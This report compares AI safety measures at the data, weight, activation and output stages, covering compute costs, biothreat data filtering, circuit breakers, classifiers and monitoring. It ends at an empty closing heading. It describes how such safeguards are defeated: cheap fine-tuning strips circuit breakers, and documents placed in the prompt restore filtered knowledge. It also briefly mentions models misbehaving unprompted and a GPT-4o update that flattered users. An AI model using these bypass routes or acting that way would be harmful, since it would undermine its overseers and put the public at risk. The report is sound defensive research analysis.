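# What AI safety measures cost, cover and miss at the data, weight, activation and output stages

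## Four places to intervene and how to count the cost

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. To make a model safer, a developer can work on its training data, its weights, its activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes each token), or the text that goes in and comes out. Measures at these four places differ widely in cost, and some may cost little because they address very little.

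Safeguards need to address two dangers. In misuse, a person gets the model's help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack or a weapon. In misbehaviour, the model does harm that nobody asked for. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between misuse and malfunction, but counts plain factual errors as malfunctions. When OpenAI described its safeguards for Astra, a 2026 model with strong hacking abilities, it warned that a misaligned model could cause cyber harm without a malicious user, even inside the company before release. A filter on customers' requests would not prevent such harm, since it would not begin with a customer's request.

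### From corpus to answer

Olmo 3 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its construction. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of web pages, academic papers and computer code. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, the model learned to predict 5.93 trillion tokens of this text. It then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen its mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and on 50 billion tokens that included many long documents. In post-training, the developers trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

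A data measure acts before training. The developer removes documents on, say, biological weapons, so that the model never learns from them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the reason to start this early is that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and developers find it hard to remove afterwards. The drawback is that developers may not discover a badly chosen filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train again from scratch.

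Most weight measures are applied during post-training. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF partly to teach models to refuse requests. This training usually leaves dangerous knowledge in the network but makes the model less likely to use it.

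Activation measures work while the model runs. Steering changes the activations to change the model's behaviour, and a probe, a very small classifier, checks them for signs of trouble. Input and output measures work outside the network. Classifiers check requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user, and monitors read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) or its actions.

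Some methods belong to more than one stage. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that changes a model's weights using a training objective defined on its activations. The researchers attach small trainable additions to a finished model and train them on two sets of text. The objective penalises any similarity between the new activations and the original model's on harmful text, until the two point in unrelated directions, and penalises any difference on ordinary text. After training, harmful responses break down into nonsense or refusal. No detector has to run when people use the model, so this report counts the method's cost at the weight stage.

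A probe also spans two stages, but differently: it reads activations to inform a decision about text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag harmful requests to Google's model. Other developers can use the same technique to stop an answer partway through. The network has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

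### Two rules for counting computation

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived two approximations that engineers still use. Let N be the number of weights, or parameters, and D the number of training tokens. To process a token, the network runs a forward pass, in which it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, or 2N per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The total is about 6N per training token and 6ND for the whole run.

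For a model with 7 billion parameters and Olmo's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens:

- Training: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5.93 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs.
- Generating one token: 2 × (7 × 10⁹) = 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs.

A 500-token answer therefore takes about 7 trillion FLOPs, and the pretraining run takes as much compute as generating about 18 trillion tokens. Olmo's two shorter stages before post-training add only about 2.5% to that compute.

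The rules ignore attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts attention at under 10% of the total compute for the models it covers. But the attention term grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan's formula, in a network whose internal vectors hold 4,096 numbers (a typical width at this size), it equals 2N at roughly 49,000 tokens, so the rule badly understates the compute needed for very long documents. Many recent models also activate only part of the network for each token, and for those N should count only the active parameters.

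More seriously, a 6ND estimate leaves out everything except the final, successful run. Ettinger and colleagues report that the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Nine of those days went to post-training, where the team repeated runs to find good settings, evaluated many versions and lost time to crashes. Much safety training happens at this stage, so a 6ND estimate will understate its cost.

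### Fixed cost and per-use cost

Some safeguards cost money once and others cost money on every request. A single formula holds both:

total cost = F + vQ

F is the fixed cost, incurred once per model, v is the cost per unit of use, and Q is the amount of use, in tokens or requests. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) applies this split to whole models. For a model with N parameters, it adds 6N floating-point operations for each training token to 2N for each token processed in use. It shows that a developer can lower v by raising F. A developer who expects 2 trillion tokens of use could replace a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one trained for longer, get the same quality, and use 17% less computation over the model's lifetime.

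Safeguards allow the same trade. A filtered corpus or a circuit breaker has a substantial F and a v of zero. A monitor has to run for as long as the model does, and its v depends almost entirely on its size. For the 7-billion-parameter model the rules give:

| Computation | FLOPs per token | Overhead on generation |
|---|---|---|
| The model generates a token | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | – |
| A monitor of equal size reads it | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 100% |
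| A classifier a tenth of the size reads it | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 10% |
| A linear probe reads 4,096 activations | 8.2 × 10³ | 0.00006% |

Kramár and colleagues make the same point about monitors as large as the model they check, which can double the cost of a service. The cheapest safeguard over a model's life depends on Q, which the developer has to guess in advance. The fixed cost F can also recur, because a new model needs its own filtered training run and a classifier needs retraining when attackers find a way around it.

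### What computing figures leave out

Counting FLOPs leaves out human labour, such as the work of experts who label examples to train classifiers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this labelling by reasoning from a written policy to a verdict, though OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still do better. The reasoning model can also be slow and need a lot of computation, so the developer is choosing whether to add human labour to F or computation to v. Staff costs are also large outside labelling. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that running GPT-5 involved about $1 billion in staff pay and $4 billion in computation, though the staff figure rests on a guess about how employees divide their time.

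Safety measures can also make a model less capable. Researchers call this loss, together with any added expense, the alignment tax. Zou and colleagues compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality scored out of ten. The ordinary version scored 7.60, their circuit-breaker version scored 7.53, and a version trained against a stock of known attacks scored 6.00. That last model had a different post-training history, so the attack training may not account for the whole drop. Still, a loss of that size would matter more to most customers than a few per cent of extra computation.

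Safeguards also block some harmless requests. A false positive is a harmless request or output that the safeguard flags, and even a low rate produces many of them when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and a hundred are harmful. A classifier that catches ninety of the hundred and wrongly flags 0.3% of the rest raises about 3,000 false alarms, so about 97 of every 100 flags are on harmless requests. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Deliberate limits on access also block harmless use, even without any classifier error. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its restrictions will stop some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own weaknesses.

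Delay can exceed all of these. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models after a security incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when it published the account. OpenAI gave no price for the lost time, and one can't be calculated from a FLOP count.

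### Coverage, tampering and who holds the weights

A safeguard's coverage is the set of threats, users and settings for which it works at all. Coverage is separate from accuracy. A classifier may be excellent at detecting questions about biological weapons and still do nothing about hacking, or about a model that misbehaves during its own training. A single method can also work better against some threats than others. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful text from the training data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing abuse.

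Coverage depends most on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send it requests. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Whoever holds the weights can switch off any external filter, as Casper and colleagues point out, and can train the model further to remove its refusals. In the formula, the developer of an open-weight model neither incurs nor controls v. The person running the model can set v to zero, which leaves only the safeguards in the data and the weights.

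The developer also can't recall an open model. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. It also notes that the risk is partly limited because the largest open models need expensive hardware and expertise, so for now it comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This limit doesn't apply to a 7-billion-parameter model.

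For open models, then, much depends on tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to restore an ability or behaviour that the developer removed. Researchers measure it in training steps, tokens, computation or effort, which makes results hard to compare. Casper and colleagues find that papers proposing new defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more. When other teams attack the same kinds of post-training defence, the best withstand only several hundred training steps.

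A result that looks good when measured in training steps may be less impressive when measured in money. Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, roughly 1/60,000 of the compute used to pretrain it. At the speed and processor price that Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo, this takes under four processor-hours and costs about seven dollars. Finding suitable training text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computation, but Casper and colleagues consider even that uncertain.

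### An overhead needs a base

Developers usually report a safeguard's overhead, the extra computation it requires, as a percentage of some baseline, and the baseline matters more than the percentage. OpenAI puts its monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model rather than updating its weights. A reader could easily misremember this as 20% of all OpenAI's computing, which would be far more.

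Twenty per cent of a company's whole computing budget is much more than twenty per cent of the inference it monitors. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on computation in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to research and training and $2.7 billion to inference. Twenty per cent of the total would be $1.36 billion. Twenty per cent of inference would be $540 million if the company monitored all of it, and $135 million, about a tenth of the first figure, if it monitored a quarter. This comparison still simplifies OpenAI's case, because much of the inference OpenAI monitors happens during training and evaluation, which a company's accounts would normally list under research.

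The same difficulty affects comparisons between a company's own announcements. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, it wrote that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of "total compute" in some recent launches. That 16% could easily be more compute than the 20% if the total covers everything a product runs on and the monitored share is only part of a laboratory's inference.

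## Filtering biothreat text out of an open model's training data

Filtering the training data is the earliest of the safeguards that stay with a model after its weights are public. Some large developers already do this. In 2025 OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material on its open-weight model. But the companies publish very little about what they remove or what difference it makes. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, attributes this to competition and worry about copyright (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*).

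EleutherAI ran the experiment in public with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch, varying only the training text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens from web pages, then 50 billion in a final "annealing" stage with more scientific papers and worked questions. Because the architecture, settings and number of tokens stayed the same, the team could attribute differences between the models to the filter.

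The team tested for what it calls biothreat proxy knowledge, a stand-in for weapons knowledge. It consists of virology and genetics facts that are harmless in themselves but that a person would need before attempting something worse. WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of 1,273 four-choice questions, tests for this knowledge. Its makers also supplied 24,453 papers that contain the proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. The proxy papers represent the forget domain, which is the knowledge the model should lack. General biology falls in the retain domain, which is the knowledge it should keep.

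### A word list, then a classifier

The filter is a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute checks every document and passes only suspicious ones to a detector that needs more. To build the first detector, the team used Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, to extract technical terms from the proxy papers, then kept the 6,178 terms that appeared often enough in those papers relative to general biology. The detector searches for these terms by plain text matching, so it runs on ordinary processors. Of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents, 91.58% contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set.

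In tests, the word list caught 98% of the proxy documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The test set was full of difficult cases, so that share would not hold for the web at large. Still, the list could flag public-health advice about covering a cough as easily as a laboratory protocol.

The second stage is meant to keep such documents in the training data. The team fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small network for classifying text, on 198,184 labelled examples and used it to score each flagged document. They removed a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose this low cut-off because they preferred losing harmless biology text to letting proxy knowledge through. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same pipeline removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

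The paper's main results concern two versions of the filter, which have slightly misleading names. The "strong filter" uses the word list alone and discards everything it flags, removing 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The "weak filter" treats the pretraining text the same way and uses the classifier only on the annealing text, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The two models therefore differ only in their last 50 billion tokens.

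Removing documents can skew the comparison, because a model trained on less science may do worse at biology for that reason alone. For the weak filter's annealing stage, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. The team also trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through their data, so that they too reached 550 billion tokens.

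### Under 1% of the arithmetic, 18% of the chip time

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the full cascade, applied to both stages of training, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.83% of the compute used to train one model. The weak filter took less, 0.61%, because it never ran the classifier on the pretraining text. Generating synthetic examples to train the classifier took about half of the full cascade's compute, and reading the corpus took less than a third.

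For that percentage, the team counted 8.32 training operations per parameter per token instead of the 6 in the standard 6ND rule, mainly because its software saved memory by computing some activations twice. Under the standard rule, the full cascade comes to about 1.2% of training compute, which is still small.

Chip time gives a different picture. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision used here, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that in useful work:

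- Filtering: 1.5 days × 24 hours × 80 chips = 2,880 chip-hours.
- Training: 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.28 × 10²² FLOPs, which at 40% utilisation takes about 16,000 chip-hours.

The team reports that training took 15,632 chip-hours, which is close to the estimate. Filtering took about 18% as much chip time as training, a proportion more than twenty times its share of the FLOPs.

The chips must have done little arithmetic for most of those hours. Averaged over 2,880 hours, the classifier's work on the corpus used less than 1% of each chip's peak speed. The paper doesn't break the time down, but matching text and moving files involve almost no FLOPs, and a small network rarely keeps a large chip busy. Anyone who rents chips by the hour also pays for idle time, so 18% is the better guide to what this run would have cost.

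Filtering could cost less than that figure. A developer could run the word list on cheap machines and rent H100s only for the 8% of documents that need the classifier. Filtering also takes a smaller share of training compute as models grow, because the filter processes the same corpus whatever the model's size. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, 2,880 chip-hours would be under 2% of the training total.

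At $2 per chip-hour, the price the Olmo team used, the filtering run would cost about $5,800 and one training run about $31,000. The project's pretraining runs fell under a $476,000 computing contract. These runs were needed because the only way to learn what a filter does is to train models with and without it. WMDP's datasets and evaluations cost more than $200,000 to make, and they gave EleutherAI papers that experts had already labelled. A developer who wanted to filter another subject might have to pay for that labelling itself, which would be a fixed cost like the others.

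### Scores before any tampering

A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the answers. Choosing the longest option every time scores 46%, and three stronger models each got at least half the questions right from the answer options alone. The team dropped the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly, which left 868 "robust" ones. It also built a harder version, called a cloze test, which doesn't show the model the options. The test instead checks which of the four answers the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

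| Test (% correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, robust multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

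Both filters bring the model down to about chance on the cloze test but leave it nine or ten points above chance on multiple choice, which may reflect leftover knowledge or test-taking tricks. The drop does not come from unfamiliarity with exams, because when the unfiltered and weakly filtered models got extra practice on multiple-choice questions, both gained about two points and the gap between them stayed.

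Filtering reduces general ability only slightly. The strong filter lowers the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowers it. The weak filter raises the LAMBADA score by seven points, but elsewhere in the paper the unfiltered model scores 51.9 on the same test, which would shrink the gain to about two points. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, an article that accompanied the paper, concludes that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much, since removing nearly a tenth of the documents barely affected the models.

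For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking retrains a finished model so that its activations on harmful text become useless. The team used it with and without latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during training to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model to withhold them anyway. In O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), the longer first version of the paper, the two versions did about equally well overall, though the one with latent adversarial training tended to hold up better against some adversarial prompts.

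Circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well. Circuit breaking suppressed more biothreat knowledge on the multiple-choice test and slightly less on the cloze test, and each method was better at resisting a different family of adversarial prompts. On these results alone, a developer who never lets anyone else change the weights would have little reason to filter, since circuit breaking can be added to an existing model.

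### Ten thousand steps of further training

Filtering holds up better than circuit breaking once somebody can change the weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model further on about 305 million tokens of scientific papers from the forget domain, over 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights). Every model improved, but the circuit-broken ones returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training, while the filtered ones were still noticeably below it at the end. The researchers describe this as more than ten times the resistance of the post-training methods, and they found no earlier study that had tested a comparable defence for as many steps.

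The team also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training, while the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change. Businesses often fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they can disable circuit breaking without meaning to. It probably fails because it trains the model not to use knowledge that is still in the network, and a modest change to the weights can make that knowledge usable again, whereas a filtered model has much less of it to recover.

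The cost of 10,000 training steps is a weak barrier. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single H200, a later Nvidia chip, and costs roughly $50. They conclude that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100. "Reversing" is too strong, because the filtered models had closed much of the gap with the unfiltered one, but not all of it, when the training stopped. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands.

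EleutherAI defends the result by suggesting that assembling suitable text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert time. Genuinely dangerous text should be harder to find than the published papers used in this experiment. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how the quality of the text affects the success of the training, and the $50 estimate assumes that the attacker already has the text. EleutherAI therefore claims "tamper-resistance" and not "tamper-robustness". It expects filtering to hold off people who are short of data, but not to withstand unlimited training on good material.

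Two papers tried to improve on filtering, with opposite results. *Deep Ignorance* mixed deliberately false biology into the annealing text, in the hope that false beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This gave no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions, perhaps because even false biology taught them the vocabulary. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success by combining filtering with training that pushed the model away from the forget domain at intervals throughout pretraining. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, with medical text standing in for biothreat text, bringing the model up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than twenty times as many tokens as after filtering alone. If the same factor held for larger models, the $50 attack would cost $1,000.

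### When the user supplies the missing text

A model can use facts it never learned if someone includes them in the prompt. To measure this, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 proxy papers. The closed-book version of the test gives the model only the question, while the open-book version adds the abstract, which contains the answer.

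The filtered models did little better than guessing on closed-book questions, but they came close to the unfiltered model on open-book ones, where they had the relevant text to read. The filter had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them, which is unsurprising given how well the models kept their general skills. A search tool or a folder of papers can therefore make up for much of the missing knowledge.

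Circuit breaking helps with this weakness because it acts on what the model is processing, whatever the source. When the researchers added it to the filtered models, with or without latent adversarial training, the models failed to answer the biology questions even when the abstract was in the prompt. The combination also resisted some adversarial prompts and direct interference with the activations better than filtering alone, and it did about as well on the other tests.

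The team then combined the two attacks, training the model further before giving it the open-book test. No combination of defences withstood this. The earlier results explain the failure, since further training removes the circuit breaker and the abstract supplies what the filter took out. Two layers protect better than one only if an attacker can't defeat them one at a time, and anyone who holds the weights can do so.

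The same weakness could be useful on a hosted model, where users can't retrain anything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dual-use biology out of the model and store it in a separate library, connected to the model only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory could then get full help while other users got a model without that knowledge.

How serious the open-book failure is for open models depends on how much a model helps someone who already has the documents. In 2025 the team thought it helped little, and a footnote in the first version of the paper argued that someone with a search tool could simply read the results. The lead author has since changed his mind. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) blamed the footnote on thinking too much about the chatbots of the time. He wrote that he knows how to code and still gets "tremendous uplift" from a group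 of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. He now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models and worries that his paper "painted a too rosy picture" of it. The paper's data supported this view from the start, because they included the combined attack, but capable assistants have since become more useful to people who already have the documents.

### From a small model and a quiz to real risks

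Filtering seems to work much better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. With no attack, the filtered model complied with fewer harmful requests than the unfiltered one. Under one kind of adversarial prompt it did worse, scoring 0.85 for harmful compliance against 0.67, and further training broke down both models' resistance about equally. The researchers suspect this is because technical facts are precise and come from a small set of documents, whereas abuse or a willingness to obey doesn't depend on particular facts and can be learned from any text. If they are right, a data filter covers misuse that depends on specialist knowledge but offers little protection against a model that misbehaves unprompted.

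The benchmark is also limited because WMDP-Bio tests only recall of facts. It doesn't test whether a model could plan an experiment, find the fault in a failed one or interpret an image, and any of these may matter more to a would-be attacker than recall. A fall in score from 43% to 34% therefore can't be converted into a reduction in risk.

The models were also weak. The team stopped training at 550 billion tokens, under a tenth of Olmo 3's pretraining, once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the full benchmark. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size. So the filter had less knowledge to suppress than it would in a good small model, let alone a leading one. The team did not train any of its models to hold a conversation, reason at length or use tools.

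Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in two studies, but in one of them further training undid most of that effect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing whole documents left a model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual tokens lowered that fraction to less than 1/7,000. Maiwald and colleagues kept viral proteins out of the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened up to 3 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, and became more expensive to close. Even at that size, further training closed it almost completely for less than $80.

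Neither study tests a model large enough that it might reconstruct knowledge filtered out of its training data. One reader of O'Brien's original announcement objected that a sufficiently capable model could do this from general chemistry and biology, and that the only way to prevent it would be to damage the reasoning that makes the model useful. Quiz results from a 7-billion-parameter model can't settle whether that objection is right.

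The closest thing to a full-scale test of filtering comes from cybersecurity. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, having removed cybersecurity material from both the training corpus and the reinforcement learning. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, several hundred times the size of EleutherAI's models. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that it scored 81% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without these measures. It was still better at cyberattacks than the model it replaced. Hacking may be harder to filter than virology because so much of it is ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts filtering among the most durable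 defences, but adds that researchers have yet to establish which training text produces which abilities.

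## Anthropic's data filtering experiments and its turn to classifiers

EleutherAI wanted a safeguard that could still work after a model's weights were released. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and can check every request, so a data filter would have to add to its existing defences. In August 2025 the company published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which tested such a filter by training pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair learned from unfiltered text, and the other from text without the documents that a classifier had judged harmful. The filter covered a wider range of weapons than EleutherAI's, including chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as biological ones.

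### Choosing a classifier that can read a whole corpus

The team compared several detectors. The cheapest searched for worrying names from a list. A more expensive one was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The most expensive was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's stronger models, which judged each document against a written description of harmful content. The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that the detector flags) and is 1 for a perfect detector. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model 0.94.

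The small model needed less compute. Under the 2N and 6N rules, a classifier as large as the model being trained would add a third to the training compute, while one a hundredth of the size would add about 0.3%. Chen and colleagues say only that their classifier is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and that the trained models are "medium", so outsiders can't work out the actual overhead.

The F1 scores were a poor guide to how well the filters worked. The team had no labelled documents, so it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them. Answers to weapons-related questions from the WMDP benchmark served as harmful examples, and answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions served as harmless ones. On the real corpus, a two-step filter that added Sonnet's judgement to the small model's did worse than the small model alone. Models trained on its output scored slightly higher on weapons questions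 than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit either, so they kept the small model by itself. A developer apparently can't choose a filter from classifier scores and has to train models to compare filters, which adds to the fixed cost.

### A third of a small number

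The headline result was a 33% fall in harmful capability. The raw scores moved much less. On WMDP's four-choice questions, the unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered model 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Guessing scores 25%, so Chen and colleagues measured from there:

- Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance.
- Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance.
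- Relative fall: (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 33%.

Subtracting chance is reasonable, because a model that knew nothing would still score 25%, but the remaining score is so small that a drop of 2.9 points looks large. If we simplify by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in every hundred and the filtered one about 8. If the margins are standard errors, the relative fall could easily be 28% or 39%. The team also chose its filter and cut-off after seeing scores on these questions, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

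The same arithmetic applied to EleutherAI's weak filter gives larger reductions:

| Comparison | Unfiltered (%) | Filtered (%) | Fall in points | Fall relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, WMDP | 33.7 | 30.8 | 2.9 | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, robust multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 9.0 | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, cloze | 36.3 | 26.8 | 9.5 | 84% |

The questions and models differ, so the table can't show which team built the better filter. It does show how much the percentage depends on the test. EleutherAI's two rows compare the same pair of models, and the scores fall by nearly the same number of points, but the percentages differ.

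At the chosen cut-off, Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, natural science, prose or code, though the mathematics results were noisy. The researchers drew the filtered and unfiltered training sets from a larger pool so that each had the same number of examples. They left open how much of the knowledge lost through filtering an attacker could restore by further training or by putting documents in the prompt.

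### Wei's case against filtering for chemical and biological misuse

Anthropic did not adopt filtering as its main safeguard against these weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, explained why in a post on X in the first half of 2026. He first acknowledged that filtering has an advantage, because neither a jailbreak nor a thief who steals the weights can extract something dangerous that the model never learned.

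Wei objected that Anthropic could not get this advantage without giving up too much. Removing only the text directly about chemical and biological weapons had fairly little effect on models' abilities in those fields, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei allowed that more research might have improved those results, but he expected success to require removing a great deal of ordinary biology and chemistry, and he doubted that the reduction in risk would justify the loss to science. He also expected filtering to matter less as models learn to do their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering for that too, but it did not provide enough assurance.

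Wei gave no figures, but the published experiment fits his first point. A filter narrow enough to leave natural science intact removed only about a third of the measured weapons knowledge, so the model kept the other two thirds. Chen and colleagues presented the same result as a success because the filter did so little harm to the model's other capabilities. Both views are consistent with the data, but they differ over whether filtering has to make a model safe or only somewhat less dangerous.

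Wei preferred Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic uses to screen requests and answers, because the company can update them when somebody finds a new attack. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they were already central to its defences when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Chen and colleagues published their filtering work three months later, so the classifiers were not a late replacement for filtering. The filter for the training data was itself the same kind of classifier. Anthropic could run such a classifier once over the training data or run it on every request, and it put its main effort into the second.

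Flexibility is a major benefit of classifiers, which Anthropic must keep paying to run. Anthropic can exempt a vetted customer from some classifier blocks while leaving them on for everyone else. Data filtering allows no such exceptions, and in a later article on dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, Anthropic called it "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities.

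Wei limited his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He thought filtering might still suit subjects with few legitimate uses, or papers on how developers keep AI systems under control. Chen and colleagues had similarly suggested removing research that describes effective strategies for deception or sabotage, so that a model would be less able, and perhaps less inclined, to misbehave. Filtering would then address misbehaviour by the model as well as misuse by people, but their experiment tested only weapons knowledge.

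### Whether Anthropic filtered Claude Opus 4

In the discussion of Wei's post, one participant said that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN material out of Claude Opus 4's training data, supposedly to keep the model below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic requires ASL-3 protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. If true, this would be a rare test of filtering on a leading commercial model.

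Anthropic's descriptions of Claude Opus 4 do not establish whether the company filtered particular subjects out of the model's training data. The *System Card* (2025) mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including the removal of duplicates and classification, but does not name any subject. Anthropic's list of ASL-3 deployment measures includes classifiers, monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks and access controls, but no data filter. Because that list covers protections around a finished model, the omission is weak evidence that Anthropic did not filter the training data by subject.

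Regardless of what data Anthropic removed, it could not show that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. In one trial, small groups spent up to two days on a weapons-planning exercise. Those with basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The ratio, about 2.5, was under the 2.8 that Anthropic treated as acceptable, but it was so close that Anthropic could not rule out the higher risk. Participants could use Claude's research tools, and Anthropic also gave the model search tools when testing its knowledge. Data filtering is much less effective in these conditions than in a closed-book test, because the model can search for information it did not learn in training.

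### O'Brien's reply

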